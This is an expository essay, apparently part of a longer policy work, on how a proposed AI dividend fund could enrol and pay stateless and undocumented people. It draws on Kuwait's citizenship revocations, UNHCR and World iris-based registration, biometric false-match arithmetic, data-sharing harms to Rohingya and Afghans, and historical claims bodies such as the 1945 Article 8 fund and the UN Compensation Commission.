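The Bidoon are stateless people, most of whom have lived in Kuwait all their lives. The nationality law of 1959 gave full citizenship to people whose families had settled there before 1920, and many nomadic families had no documents to prove they had. The government has classed the Bidoon as illegal residents since 1986. Estimates of their number range from 83,000 to 180,000, according to Freer. They do not receive the housing or electricity subsidies that citizens get, but the United Nations has paid some of them compensation for Iraq's 1990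 invasion.

In March 2024 Kuwait's government began revoking people's citizenship. Officials put the total at about 50,000 by August 2025 and stopped publishing regular figures soon afterwards. The Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by April 2026, or 4.6% of citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. The children and grandchildren of those affected often lose their citizenship too. An unnamed Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the true total could be 250,000 to 300,000.

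Kuwait is continuing its campaign to revoke citizenship, and removed the citizenship of 415 more people in October (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026) and 33 in early December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

If Kuwait divided a fixed sum equally among 1.545 million citizens, removing 71,059 of them would raise each remaining share by about 4.8%, and removing 250,000 would raise it by 19%. Kuwait does not pay equal shares, so any saving goes to the state budget first, but the amounts are large enough that saving money is a plausible motive.

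Officials have supported this explanation. The interior minister said that Kuwait needed a new citizenship law partly to stop abuse of welfare benefits (Sergie 2026, *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*). Kuwait has run deficits for much of the past decade, and subsidies and salaries take up 80% of its budget. The state also demands that people accused of fraud repay past benefits.

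But more than half of the people who had lost Kuwaiti citizenship by August 2025 were women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaiti men, and the government said they could keep their benefits. The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025) reported that the offer applied to women who had "regularised their status". If the government honoured the offer, revoking their citizenship would save little.

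Kuwait has not honoured the offer consistently. Benswait's *A Crisis of Statelessness* describes women who lost permanent jobs and had their pensions disrupted. New Lines Magazine interviewed a mother who feared she could no longer pay her rent without her state allowance. Kuwait does not allow dual nationality, so many of the women had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti and are now stateless.

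The timing suggests a political motive more than a financial one. The deficits were years old when Emir Mishal took power in December 2023. He raised the citizenship issue in a speech four days later, and the government began the campaign less than three months after that. It paused its weekly announcements during the Iran war of 2026, when its finances were getting worse, and resumed them days after the ceasefire.

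The choice of people supports the same conclusion. Those who lost their citizenship include critics of the emir such as Mohammed al-Mail, who has had asylum in Britain since 2017, according to Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*. Ending al-Mail's citizenship cannot have saved much money. When asked whether the campaign might shrink the number of Kuwaitis, the interior minister replied, "Let the population be whatever it will", as long as it came from native families.

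Political rivals had used Kuwait's citizenship list before. In the 1960s and 1970s, a member of the ruling family registered large numbers of Bedouin, people from nomadic tribes, as full citizens to win their votes. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975. Many of their descendants later joined the opposition in parliament. Claire Beaugrand, a scholar of the Bidoon, argues in Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait* that the emir wants to return to the narrower citizenry that existed before these groups gained political power.

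Political motives therefore better explain who lost citizenship and when. Oil money still matters, because the opposition that grew out of those tribes was demanding a fairer share of it. Beaugrand also thinks the authorities probably expected to save on salaries and pensions. The welfare system makes exclusion a more useful political weapon, since someone who loses citizenship can lose a job, a pension and a home as well as a vote.

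People who lose Kuwaiti citizenship have little chance of reversing the decision. A decree of April 2026 sharply limits courts' power to review nationality decisions, and further changes in July ended naturalisation, according to *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* by ADHRB, a rights group that covers the Gulf. An AI fund that relied on Kuwait's list of citizens would stop paying people as soon as the government removed them, but one that enrolled every living person would keep paying them.

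### What officials gain by adding names

The incentive reverses when an outside donor pays an authority for each person on its list. At $43 a head, every false name brings in another $43, and the authority loses nothing. A camp leader who collects for other families has a similar reason not to report deaths and departures.

American tribes have had incentives both to expand and to limit their membership. Before the casino era, according to Galanda Broadman, tribal governments often wanted large memberships because they saw strength in numbers and because federal agencies gave more money to tribes with more members. But when tribes divided casino profits among members, a larger membership meant a smaller payment for each.

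A list can be far too long even if nobody has cheated. If an authority collected $43 a year for everyone on UNRWA's old register in Lebanon, it would receive about $11 million a year for people who lived elsewhere.

A government that both collects and distributes the money can keep it without using false names. If Bangladesh collected the Rohingya's shares and did not pass them on, it would gain about $52 million a year.

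The fund should use the same list to calculate how much to send and to decide whom to pay. It should release each person's money only when that person can receive it, and return any unclaimed share to a reserve in that person's name. An official would then gain nothing by adding a false name or leaving out a real one, unless the official could also collect the payment.

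## Proving who someone is without state papers

A fund that pays people directly has to recognise them even if they have no document that a bank or an official would accept. If it pays everyone alive, it needs to know only that each claimant is a living person who has not already enrolled, not their name or nationality. Fingerprint and iris scanners can check this well for a few million people. Among billions, even a tiny error rate could wrongly turn away tens of millions. The records are also dangerous in the wrong hands, as Rohingya refugees and Afghans have found.

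### What a universal payment needs to know

A passport settles several questions that officials often treat as one, but someone without a passport has to settle each separately.

| Question | Evidence without state papers | Payment to everyone alive | Payment to one country's citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a living person? | Meeting her, or a scanner that detects fakes | Needed | Needed |
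| Has she already enrolled? | Comparing her fingerprints or irises with everyone else's | Needed | Needed |
| Does she meet the membership rule? | Witnesses, old records, an interview | Not needed, because being alive is the rule | Needed |

A uniqueness check, such as a fingerprint search, shows only whether someone has already enrolled, not their nationality. A genuine birth certificate cannot replace this check, because its holder may have enrolled before under another name. When the fund later pays someone, it must also check that the person collecting is the person who enrolled. This is much easier because it requires comparing them with one record instead of billions.

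A fund that started with the poorest people would need evidence of poverty as well as identity. It could avoid testing each household by choosing poor areas, such as a refugee camp and the villages around it, and paying everyone there who enrolled.

Requiring official papers would exclude about one person in ten. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) gives the same estimate and places most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and low-income countries. The total is almost 180 times the number of people UNHCR counts as stateless. More than half of those without proof of identity are children whose births nobody registered.

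People often cannot get identity papers because they lack the documents needed to apply. According to the World Bank's *Global Dataset*, at least 90 countries require everyone to show a birth certificate when registering for national identification. Among adults without identification in low-income countries, 46% cited document requirements as a reason and 44% cited the distance to a registration office. At least 94 countries let non-nationals register, so some stateless people could get an identity card without becoming citizens.

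### How UNHCR registers refugees

UNHCR has long registered people who have no papers. It first collected biometric data in 2002, when it scanned the irises of Afghan refugees in Pakistan to make sure that each received a cash grant only once.

Registration starts at a reception desk, where staff can compare a newcomer's fingerprints or irises with existing records. UNHCR's *Implementing registration within an identity management framework* tells staff not to register someone who already has a record in the same country. If the record is in another country, the two offices arrange to transfer the case. An office without an internet connection can search only its local records, so it may miss someone who registered elsewhere.

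An interviewer then explains the process to her individually. Staff must tell her that registration is voluntary, that UNHCR may share basic details with the host government, and that it will not share her data with her country of origin unless she agrees. She may refuse a scan on legitimate personal grounds, and staff should then find another way for her to get help.

The interviewer records a person's family relationships and examines any documents. Refugees may have lost their papers on the way, and a stateless person may never have had any. UNHCR lets staff consider school reports, employment contracts, membership cards and even social media accounts instead. Staff can also interview relatives separately and compare the answers. If there is no official document, they record what the person tells them.

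For everyone aged five or over, staff then scan all ten fingerprints and both irises and take a photograph, according to a UNHCR blog post by Axel Haberkorn. This usually takes about 90 seconds. If staff cannot scan a finger or an eye, they should give up after five minutes and note the reason. Each refugee receives a unique number and an identity document, and should report later births and other changes in the family. Staff should rescan children every two or three years because they grow.

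In an emergency, UNHCR's *Emergency registration* allows staff to scan only irises, which is faster, and to take fingerprints later.

Registration works as proof of identity, but it depends on funding. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) reports that national authorities and UNHCR had registered 86% of refugees and asylum-seekers individually in 2025, down from 91% a year earlier. Funding cuts reduced registration capacity by almost half, and UNHCR supported 1.9 million new registrations instead of 2.7 million. Its offices spent $337 million on registration, documents and access to asylum, against a budgeted need of $746 million. An AI fund that relied on these records would leave out the 14% who are not individually registered, so it should pay for registration as well as the dividend.

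Young children would need different treatment. UNHCR does not scan the irises or fingerprints of children under five, so a family could invent a baby with little risk of detection. The fund could save each child's share until she was old enough to scan, but poor families would then go without the money in the years when it might help her most. Paying the parents once a nurse or midwife confirmed the birth would be better, even though some false claims would get through.

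### How aid agencies pay on the record

In Jordan, aid agencies have used UNHCR's iris records to give refugees cash. UNHCR's *The Common Cash Facility* describes how the system worked in 2017. A refugee received a text message when her money was ready, went to a cash machine and looked into a camera. The machine compared her iris with UNHCR's records over an encrypted connection and released the money, without a card or a PIN. In 2016 about 40,000 families received $118 million this way.

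Smaller organisations had been paying 2.5% to 5% in bank fees, but by 2019 the fee under the shared system was 1%. The other agencies did not have to collect biometric data, because the bank's machines checked the scan against UNHCR's records. For food and other aid, UNHCR has a separate tool that checks recipients against its main biometric database and, according to Haberkorn and Jefferies, holds no biometric data of its own. A household can name someone else to collect its aid, which helps people who are too ill to queue.

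UNHCR calls the cash withdrawals fraud-proof, but the iris scan prevents fraud only at the machine. It cannot show whether the recipient lied in her registration interview, or whether a relative or camp leader takes the cash from her outside the bank.

If a refugee in Jordan did not collect her money and the agency could not reach her after several attempts, it removed her name and gave the money to a family on the waiting list. That is reasonable for aid, because another family needs the money, but a dividend fund should keep it in its reserve for unclaimed shares. The Jordanian system also depends on refugees being allowed to own phones and use a bank, which some host states do not permit.

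### The arithmetic of a uniqueness check

To be sure that nobody has enrolled twice, a fund has to compare every person with every other. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 8.2 billion people form about 3.4 × 10^19. The expected number of false matches, in which two different people appear to be the same person, is the number of pairs multiplied by the false-match rate. Even a rate of one in a trillion would produce about 34 million false matches.

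Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares this to the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. The answer is only 23, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Daugman works out how large a population N can be before at least one false match becomes more likely than not:

N ≈ √(1.386 / false-match rate)

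A good face recognition system wrongly matches one pair of people in a thousand, so comparing everyone in a group of 38 with each other will more likely than not produce a false match. Even at one pair in a trillion, the same is true for a group of 1.2 million, the number of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh.

Iris scanners tell people apart far better than face recognition does because irises vary much more than faces. Software turns each iris into a code of 2,048 ones and zeros. Codes from different eyes differ in about half of these digits, as they would by chance, while two scans of the same eye differ in far fewer. The software declares a match when the share of differing digits falls below a threshold.

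Daugman calculates that iris codes from two different eyes will disagree on 29% or less of their bits about once in 10 billion comparisons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such predictions with 1.2 trillion comparisons and found rates close to those predicted. A person's two irises are almost completely independent, so requiring both to match multiplies the two rates, giving about one false match in 10^20 comparisons.

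| Check | False-match rate | Expected false matches among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| One face | 1 in 1,000 | 34 quadrillion |
| One iris, 29% threshold | 1 in 10 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Any check with a rate of one in a trillion | 1 in 10^12 | 34 million |
| Both irises, 29% threshold | 1 in 10^20 | 0.3 |

Fingerprints can reduce the error further. If a fingerprint check with a false-match rate of one in a million were added to an iris check with a rate of one in a trillion, and the two were independent, the combined rate would be one in 10^18, leaving about 34 false matches in the whole world. Collecting both also helps people whose fingers or eyes cannot be scanned, such as labourers with worn fingertips or people with damaged eyes. But the software has less information about these people, so their risk of a false match is higher.

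Error rates also differ between populations. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* (2023) measured about 228 bits of randomness in the irises of a West African group, near the low end of the 225 to 265 bits found across ethnic groups. Daugman's figures imply that, at the same threshold, a group with 225 bits would have a false-match rate nearly 60 times that of a group with 265. The regions with the fewest identity papers could therefore have the most false matches. A stricter threshold would largely solve this, because it can cut false matches by a factor of 10,000 or more while less than doubling how often the scanner fails to recognise someone.

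These rates also apply only to good pictures. World DAO's *Biometrics*, part of the white paper for the World iris-scanning project, cautiously estimates that scans made outdoors produce a false match once in a million comparisons for each eye and fail to recognise the same eye 0.5% of the time. If a match on either eye counted as a duplicate, the system would wrongly reject almost every new person once a few million had enrolled. Requiring both eyes to match lowers the false match rate to one in a trillion, which again means about 34 million false matches if everyone in the world enrolled.

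The both-eyes rule makes cheating a little easier, since a person enrolling again needs the software to fail to match only one eye. At the cautious estimate, this would happen about 1% of the time. If 82 million people, 1% of the world, tried to enrol twice, about 820,000 would succeed. At $43 each, they would cost the fund $35 million a year. Wrongly refusing 34 million people would deprive them of about $1.5 billion a year. A fund should therefore set its scanners to avoid false matches and accept that some cheats will get through, but it would have to watch for people who spoil one scan on purpose.

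### What an appeal has to settle

In the same illustration, the software would flag about 115 million people as duplicates, and nearly a third of them would be innocent, so staff could not assume that a flagged person was lying. UNHCR tells its staff that a biometric result should not on its own exclude anyone from protection or assistance, and a fund should adopt the same rule.

An appeal against a false match can begin with a new scan, since a blurred image may have caused the error. If the match remains, a reviewer can compare the two people's photographs, ages and places of enrolment. The simplest way to disprove the match is to show that both people exist, for example by having each visit an office on the same day. Documents will not settle every case, and there were also problems with them in the UN's compensation programme for Kuwait's Bidoon.

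Some appeals will be harder to settle because the existing record is wrong. A clerical error may have put one person's scans under another's name, or an official may have registered a real woman's irises under a false name to collect her money. In the second case, her irises are already on file but she has never been paid, so the fund should correct the record instead of rejecting her. The fund must also have a way to enrol people whom no machine can scan.

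At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 34 million false matches would take about 6,700 full-time staff a year. People who appeal should keep receiving payments while they wait. Paying all 115 million flagged people for a year would cost about $5 billion, or 1.4% of the $350 billion that Sanders hopes his fund will pay out. The fund could stop paying those whose appeals failed.

### Personhood credentials and World

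A personhood credential is a digital token that lets someone prove online that she is a real person without revealing who she is. The idea grew from the need to stop one person, or one AI system, from opening thousands of accounts. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed that an issuer should give each person at most one credential, and that websites should not be able to trace or link her uses of it.

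A separate study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes three parties: the user, the issuer and the service that wants to know whether the user is a person. For a dividend, the service would be the fund. The issuer checks that the user is a living person who holds no other credential and puts one on her phone. When she claims a payment, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else about her. It also sends a code that stays the same for that fund but differs for every other service. The fund can use the code to refuse a second claim, but not to link her to records held by her bank or government.

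World, formerly called Worldcoin, is the largest attempt to prove who someone is without state papers. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. A person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, whose sensors and software check that she is a living person and not a photograph or a mask. The Orb converts images of her irises into a code, and a separate service compares it with the codes of everyone who has enrolled. If nothing matches, she receives a credential called a World ID.

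World DAO's *World ID* describes how someone who loses her phone can get a replacement credential from an Orb, but the replacement may change her code. She could then claim the same dividend payment again. For voting, World's solution is to count only people whose latest replacement came before voting opened. A fund could do the same for each payment, though anyone who lost her phone at the wrong time would have to wait for the next one. World can also cancel every credential issued by a compromised Orb. Holders would then have to visit another Orb, which would be impossible for a refugee whose camp had only one.

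World had scanned fewer than 20 million people by the end of 2025, or about one person in 400, against a goal of a billion. It attracted many of them by offering cryptocurrency, and regulators have objected to this as well as to the scanning itself:

- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop in May 2024, finding that it had no need to collect images of faces and irises.
- The data protection authority in Bavaria, which supervises the company in Europe, ordered it in December 2024 to give users a proper way to delete their data. World appealed, arguing that its codes are anonymous.
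- Brazil's authority barred payments for iris scans in January 2025, because the money could interfere with free consent.
- Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had collected Kenyans' data unlawfully and gave it seven days to delete the data.
- Colombia's regulator ordered World to close there in October 2025, and Thailand's ordered it in November to delete the data of 1.2 million people.

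If a small gift of cryptocurrency makes someone's consent to a biometric scan doubtful, a yearly AI dividend would make it more doubtful, especially for a refugee with no other income. A fund could address this by letting people refuse the scan and still receive the money after a slower check in person, as UNHCR's rules allow for aid.

### Vouching by people who know each other

Some projects avoid scanners by asking members to confirm that a newcomer is real. Proof of Humanity, which began in 2021 on the Ethereum blockchain, asked each applicant for a video, a deposit and the support of an existing member. Anyone could challenge a false entry and win the deposit. It also paid its members a token called UBI, so it was a small experiment in the kind of payment discussed here.

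Vouching suits people who have no state papers but have neighbours who have known them all their lives. However, neighbours can agree to lie. If each member may vouch for two newcomers, one dishonest member could invent two people, use them to vouch for four more, and have 2,046 false members after ten rounds. At $43 a year each, that member would collect about $88,000 a year. Requiring three people to vouch for each newcomer does not help much if three friends cheat together.

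The fund could let only people who had enrolled in person vouch for new members, and limit each to two over a lifetime. A thousand colluding members could then add at most 2,000 false members.

Other projects, such as BrightID, examine the connections between members. False accounts tend to connect heavily with each other and rarely with anyone else, so software can pick them out. But people in a remote village or a closed refugee camp connect in much the same way. Vouching is therefore better as support for an appeal, or as a way to enrol people who cannot be scanned, than as the main check.

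### What AI-made faces change

Banks and websites often check identity remotely by asking customers to photograph a document and take a video of their face. AI can now produce convincing fakes of both. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned banks that criminals were using AI-made images and altered documents to get past these checks. Software can also feed a fake video straight into the app, bypassing the camera.

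Fake faces are a serious threat to a fund that pays everyone alive, though forged documents matter little because it does not ask for any. An invented face matches nobody already enrolled, so it passes a uniqueness check, and one person with a computer could enrol thousands of people who do not exist. The fund is therefore most vulnerable when it checks that an applicant is a living person.

World DAO accepts that a phone cannot give as much assurance as an Orb, because the owner controls the phone's camera and software, so it would use face checks on phones only when little is at stake. A fund should likewise enrol people in person, on equipment it controls, and keep phones for routine payments. That makes enrolment more expensive in remote places, but a purely online system would be open to fraud by anyone with a good image generator.

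### How registration has harmed people

In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. Bangladesh and UNHCR had begun collecting the data together in 2018, when they issued the cards that refugees needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar.

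UNHCR replied that staff had asked each refugee separately whether Bangladesh could share the data with Myanmar, and that people who refused still received a card. The two accounts conflict on what staff said. But even a clear question is hard to answer freely in an interview that also decides whether your family gets food. UNHCR's rule against sharing data with a refugee's country of origin did not cover this transfer, because Bangladesh passed the data to Myanmar, whose government the refugees had fled. Under the agency's guidance, the host government's policy may govern data sharing where that government leads registration.

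The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had seized American handheld devices that soldiers had used to scan irises and fingerprints in Afghanistan. The Taliban also took over the former government's databases, including an army and police payroll system built to stop officers from collecting pay for soldiers who did not exist. Its records, about half a million in all, gave the Taliban a possible list of their former enemies. The Pentagon said that it had taken steps to protect sensitive data and that the data was not at risk of misuse, but gave no details. Human Rights Watch disagreed, warning in 2022 that the systems endangered Afghans who had worked with the previous government or its allies.

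During droughts, Kenyan citizens in the north-east, many of them ethnic Somalis, registered as refugees to get food and medical care. Years later, when they or their children applied for national identity cards, officials refused them because their fingerprints were in the refugee database. Campaigners estimated that this happened to about 40,000 people. UNHCR has supported government checks to remove Kenyans from its records, but many people waited years.

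*UNHCR and Biometrics* argues that the agency's use of biometrics fits a wider effort by states to control migration beyond their own borders. The three cases suggest that a fund should be most careful about what other authorities can learn from its list. A list containing only iris codes would be less useful to a hostile government than UNHCR's records, but a government with a scanner could still use it to check whether someone in custody had enrolled in a Rohingya camp.

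A stolen iris code also stays dangerous for life. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, points out that iris patterns, unlike passwords, are permanent.

### Designs that store less

The easiest way to protect people is to collect less information about them. UNHCR needs to know a refugee's origin and family history to protect her, but a fund that pays everyone alive could do without her name, religion, ethnicity and nationality. Its founding rules should also forbid it to tell any government whether a particular person has enrolled.

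The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a policy in 2019 under which people can keep their biometric data on a card, with no central copy. A card reader compares the holder with her card, so nobody else can use it, and an army that captures the office finds no database. This is a good design for paying people, but it cannot by itself stop one person from getting two cards, because there is no central record to check new applicants against.

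Another design divides the central database. In the system described in World DAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity compared complete codes on its own server. In 2024 World began splitting each code into random-looking pieces stored on computers run by different organisations. Together the computers can check whether a newcomer matches someone already enrolled, but none of them holds a readable code. The protection fails if the organisations combine their pieces, so the organisations should be in different countries and have no common owner.

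A fund could also keep separate regional lists. Checking the 1.2 million Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh only against each other would mean comparing about 720 billion pairs. With one iris per person and Daugman's 29% threshold, this would produce about 72 false matches, which staff could resolve by hand, so the fund would not need to store a second iris or any fingerprints. At a false match rate of one in a trillion, dividing the world into 100 equal lists would cut false matches from 34 million to about 340,000. Some people would enrol in two regions, but for most people the journey would cost more than the extra $43.

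## Who claims and decides on behalf of people without a government

A fund can enrol a Rohingya refugee without help from any state, but someone still has to claim her share when governments divide the money, and speak for her when they want to change the rules. Several times since 1945, governments have set aside international money for people who had no government to claim it. A refugee agency, a group of charities or a state that had refused them citizenship acted for them, and they had little say themselves. An AI fund could do better by obliging a UN agency to claim shares for people when no government does, and by giving people without a government their own seats on the fund's board.

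### The reparation share of 1945

In the summer of 1945 Edwin Pauley, who represented President Truman in talks on German reparations, pointed out that people whom the Nazis had made stateless "have no government to represent them". He proposed an International Board of Trustees that would receive a fixed percentage of reparations on their behalf. It would act almost as a government, deciding which claims to accept and dividing the money. According to *Restitution of Victims' Assets*, a staff report for a US presidential commission, Pauley never got to present the idea to the other Allies.

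Eighteen governments met in Paris that November and agreed on something weaker. Article 8 of the Final Act of the Paris Conference on Reparation (1945) reserved money for victims of the Nazis who were "unable to claim the assistance of any Government" that received reparations. The money would come from German assets in neutral countries, up to $25 million, and from all the "non-monetary gold" that Allied armies found in Germany. That term covered valuables the Nazis had taken from individuals, such as wedding rings and dental gold, rather than central bank reserves. The conference also asked neutral countries to hand over the assets of victims who died without heirs.

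Lacking a government was not enough to qualify. Article 8 limited aid to victims of Nazi persecution and their families in these groups:

- refugees from Nazi Germany or Austria who needed help and could not return within a reasonable time;
- Germans and Austrians still living in those countries, in exceptional cases, if they emigrated;
- people from occupied countries who could not go home and had been in concentration camps.

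The Final Act explained the camp condition partly as a way to exclude people whose loyalty to the Allies was doubtful. A Polish forced labourer who was afraid to go home, but had never been in a concentration camp, would have received nothing.

The Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees, which governments had founded in 1938, was to run the fund. In June 1946 the United States, Britain, France, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia agreed to reserve 90% of the money for Jewish victims. Two organisations would spend that share: the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, a relief charity, and the Jewish Agency for Palestine, which helped Jews settle there. The refugee committee kept control of the other 10%. The same two organisations were to receive 95% of the heirless assets.

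Jewish organisations had worked for this result. Chaim Weizmann contacted the four main Allies on behalf of several of them in the autumn of 1945, and a delegation met Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, in October. Jews had suffered most, which justified a large share. But victims with no organisation able to get such a meeting depended on others to consider their needs.

### Why Article 8 did not pay individuals

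Article 8 barred "the compensation of individual victims" and restricted spending to rehabilitation and resettlement. The conference did not explain why, but earlier American planning suggests some reasons. In 1944 a State Department committee considering an international body to resettle people the Nazis had persecuted wanted payments to reflect the cost of resettlement, because it thought returning all their property would be impractical. Article 8 also left victims free to claim against a future German government, though any help they had already received from the gold, the $25 million or the heirless assets would be deducted.

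The United States also had a financial motive. Pauley had argued that a reparations fund would relieve American and British citizens, who were already paying to feed refugees. In 1946 the State Department wanted the army to define non-monetary gold broadly because this would reduce American spending.

The fund was large enough to divide. For example, $25 million shared among 250,000 people would have given each $100, or almost $900 in 1997 prices. Families waiting in camps could have used that money, though it would not have built housing or paid for ships, and nobody asked them which they preferred.

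In 1945 US forces took control of the Gold Train, which carried jewellery, silver, carpets and other property that had mostly come from Jews under Hungarian rule. From December 1945, representatives of Hungarian Jews asked for the property's return, with the Hungarian government's support. American officials refused, saying they could not identify the owners, and made no arrangement for a Hungarian Jewish delegation to inspect the goods. Some Hungarian scholars think that surviving lists and labelled envelopes would have identified many of the owners.

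The International Refugee Organization, which had taken over the refugee committee's work, sold the train's contents in New York from June 1948. JTA's *I.R.O. Commission Gets Report on Hungarian Gold Train* (1947) had reported their value as about $15 million, but the auctions raised almost $500,000. That figure of $15 million may have been far too high, since the army was still cataloguing the goods. Even so, the owners lost the chance to recover possessions that meant more to them than the auction price.

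### What the victims received

The $25 million took more than six years to arrive. JTA's *Sweden to Contribute $14,000,000 of Nazi Funds* reported that Sweden would provide $14 million and Switzerland the other $11 million. According to the US government's Eizenstat report, quoted in Frontline's *Sweden*, the Swedish agreement of July 1946 immediately provided $12.5 million.

Switzerland was much slower, refusing to pay until the Allies settled an exchange rate for the German assets it held. It then offered an advance of up to $11.7 million for the refugees. American negotiators turned this down because they feared accepting it would remove the urgency from their larger dispute with Switzerland. According to the State Department's *Summary of the May 1997 Preliminary Report*, pressure from members of Congress and others helped persuade the United States to accept $4.7 million in 1948. The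 Allies allocated another $3 million from a final Swiss settlement in 1952, and later $3.5 million more because Portugal had not paid its expected share.

These payments add up to $23.7 million, close to the promised maximum. But the refugees had waited while the governments negotiating for them pursued other aims. Any representative with other interests could also keep people waiting. For example, a host state might delay refugees' AI payments while it bargained with a fund over its own share.

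The non-monetary gold raised little. By the end of 1950 the refugee organisation had received property from Germany that American officials valued at about $808,000, plus an unknown amount from Austria. YIVO Encyclopedia's *Restitution, Reparation, and Indemnification* calls the payments under Article 8 "disappointingly small" but credits the provision with establishing that Jews had a claim of their own, although no Allied nation represented them.

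Governments did much better. The Allies pooled more than $379 million in gold, about fifteen times the $25 million, to return to countries whose central banks had lost it. The pool included some gold from concentration camp victims, which the German central bank had melted into bars. The commission that divided the pool considered claims only from governments, so nobody could claim that gold for the victims.

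### The Claims Conference

An organization can claim money without being a government. In 1948 the American military authorities in Germany appointed the Jewish Restitution Successor Organization, a New York charity, to claim the property of Jews who had died without heirs. Facing a December deadline, its staff decided to claim everything and correct mistakes later. They copied names from land registers, tax returns and Nazi files, and filed more than 163,000 claims within months.

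Some owners who were still alive had missed the deadline and found that the organisation had claimed their property. It agreed to return what it had recovered, less a service charge, and by 1955 it had handled over 4,800 such requests. One woman complained that the army had given her property to "who knows whom". Claiming too much was probably better than leaving the property with those who held it, but it put the organisation in competition with some of the people it was meant to help.

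The Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany, or Claims Conference, had a wider task. By 1950 it was clear that Article 8 and the property claims would not cover the cost of helping survivors, and that the Allies would not force West Germany to pay more. In September 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer invited Israel and Jewish organisations elsewhere to negotiate. These organisations formed the Claims Conference, which spoke for Jews living in many countries.

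A year later the two sides signed the Luxembourg Agreement. West Germany promised 3.5 billion marks, then worth $833 million, over twelve years. Most of it went to Israel to cover the cost of settling refugees, and the rest was for rebuilding Jewish life elsewhere. Germany also began paying individual victims, and those payments grew much larger than the original settlement. In total, Germany has paid the equivalent of more than $70 billion to survivors, communities and organisations. The Claims Conference helped survivors most by helping them win a right to payments from Germany.

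The Conference spent its own money mostly through established Jewish bodies. JTA's *100,000 Jewish Victims of Nazism Benefited from German Reparations* reported that $7 million of one $9 million allocation was for relief and economic rehabilitation, and that most of this went through welfare and communal organisations, which the Conference considered the best qualified to use it.

Survivors did not elect the Conference, and many survivor groups opposed any negotiation with Germany. The YIVO Encyclopedia says the Conference's collective approach helped many communities recover, but that many survivors felt they had not received a fair share or that the organisations had disregarded their rights.

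An AI fund probably would not repeat this success. The Claims Conference had experienced member organisations, negotiated alongside a state and dealt with a German government that wanted a settlement. Rohingya refugees have no comparable advantages, and an AI company that has signed no pledge has less reason to negotiate with them than the German government did with the Claims Conference.

### Kuwait's Bidoon and the claims deadline

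After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council made Iraq liable for the damage. The UN Compensation Commission paid claims from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Governments filed claims for individuals, with a deadline of 1 January 1996. Nobody filed for the Bidoon, Kuwait's stateless residents, although many had served in its army and police and all had lived through the same occupation. The rules also allowed international organisations to file, but none took responsibility for the Bidoon.

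In March 2003 Kuwait asked the UN Compensation Commission to accept late claims for the bedoun. The commission's Governing Council agreed in July 2004 and set the terms in its *Decision concerning the filing of “late” claims of the “bedoun”* (2004). Each eligible person would receive $2,500, whatever they had lost. To qualify, a person had to have been at least 18 on the day of the invasion, lived in Kuwait from then until January 1996, suffered a direct loss, had no earlier claim, and held no nationality between January 1992 and January 1996.

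A flat payment was quick to administer, but the council's working group acknowledged that it could be less than a claimant would have received by filing on time. The commission also paid no interest, so claimants received nothing extra for the fifteen years between a loss in 1990 and the award.

The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations of the "D1" Panel of Commissioners* (2005) describes how the programme screened Bidoon for eligibility. Kuwait's civil information authority had a database of 176,968 Bidoon. A computer checked their records against the programme's conditions and marked 38,296 people as provisionally eligible.

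Registration ran from September to 31 December 2004. Claimants normally had to come in person. Officials checked their identification against the database, interviewed them and attached a photograph to the form. They sent the data to Geneva each day. The panel let relatives file for people in prison if the relatives could prove the relationship.

People the database marked as ineligible or did not list took whatever documents they had to another desk. Many of the unlisted people held a card from an interior ministry committee that kept its own list of Bidoon. The table shows what happened to each group.

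| What Kuwait's records showed | Claims | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| In the main database, marked eligible | 29,051 | 29,051 |
| In the main database, marked ineligible | 387 | 304 |
| Only on the ministry's list, marked eligible | 978 | 978 |
| Only on the ministry's list, marked ineligible or unclear | 458 | 433 |
| On neither list | 957 | 949 |
| Duplicate claims | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 31,868 | 31,715 |

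The awards totaled $79,287,500. The panel refused 153 claims, 37 because they were duplicates and 116 because the claimants were ineligible. To save time, it checked only samples from the two large groups that the records marked as eligible, but it examined every claim in the other three groups.

If the panel had relied only on the main database, 2,664 people, or about 8% of those it accepted, would have received nothing. The panel asked people on neither list for documents showing that they had lived in Kuwait before the invasion, between the invasion and the end of 1995, or after 1995. Two documents were enough, whether they were for the same period or different ones.

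The 99% acceptance rate for people on neither list is less impressive than it looks because it excludes anyone officials turned away at the desk for lacking suitable documents. More than 9,000 people whom the main database marked as eligible never filed. Some had probably died or left Kuwait, and others may not have heard in time or been afraid to come.

### Letting Kuwait file

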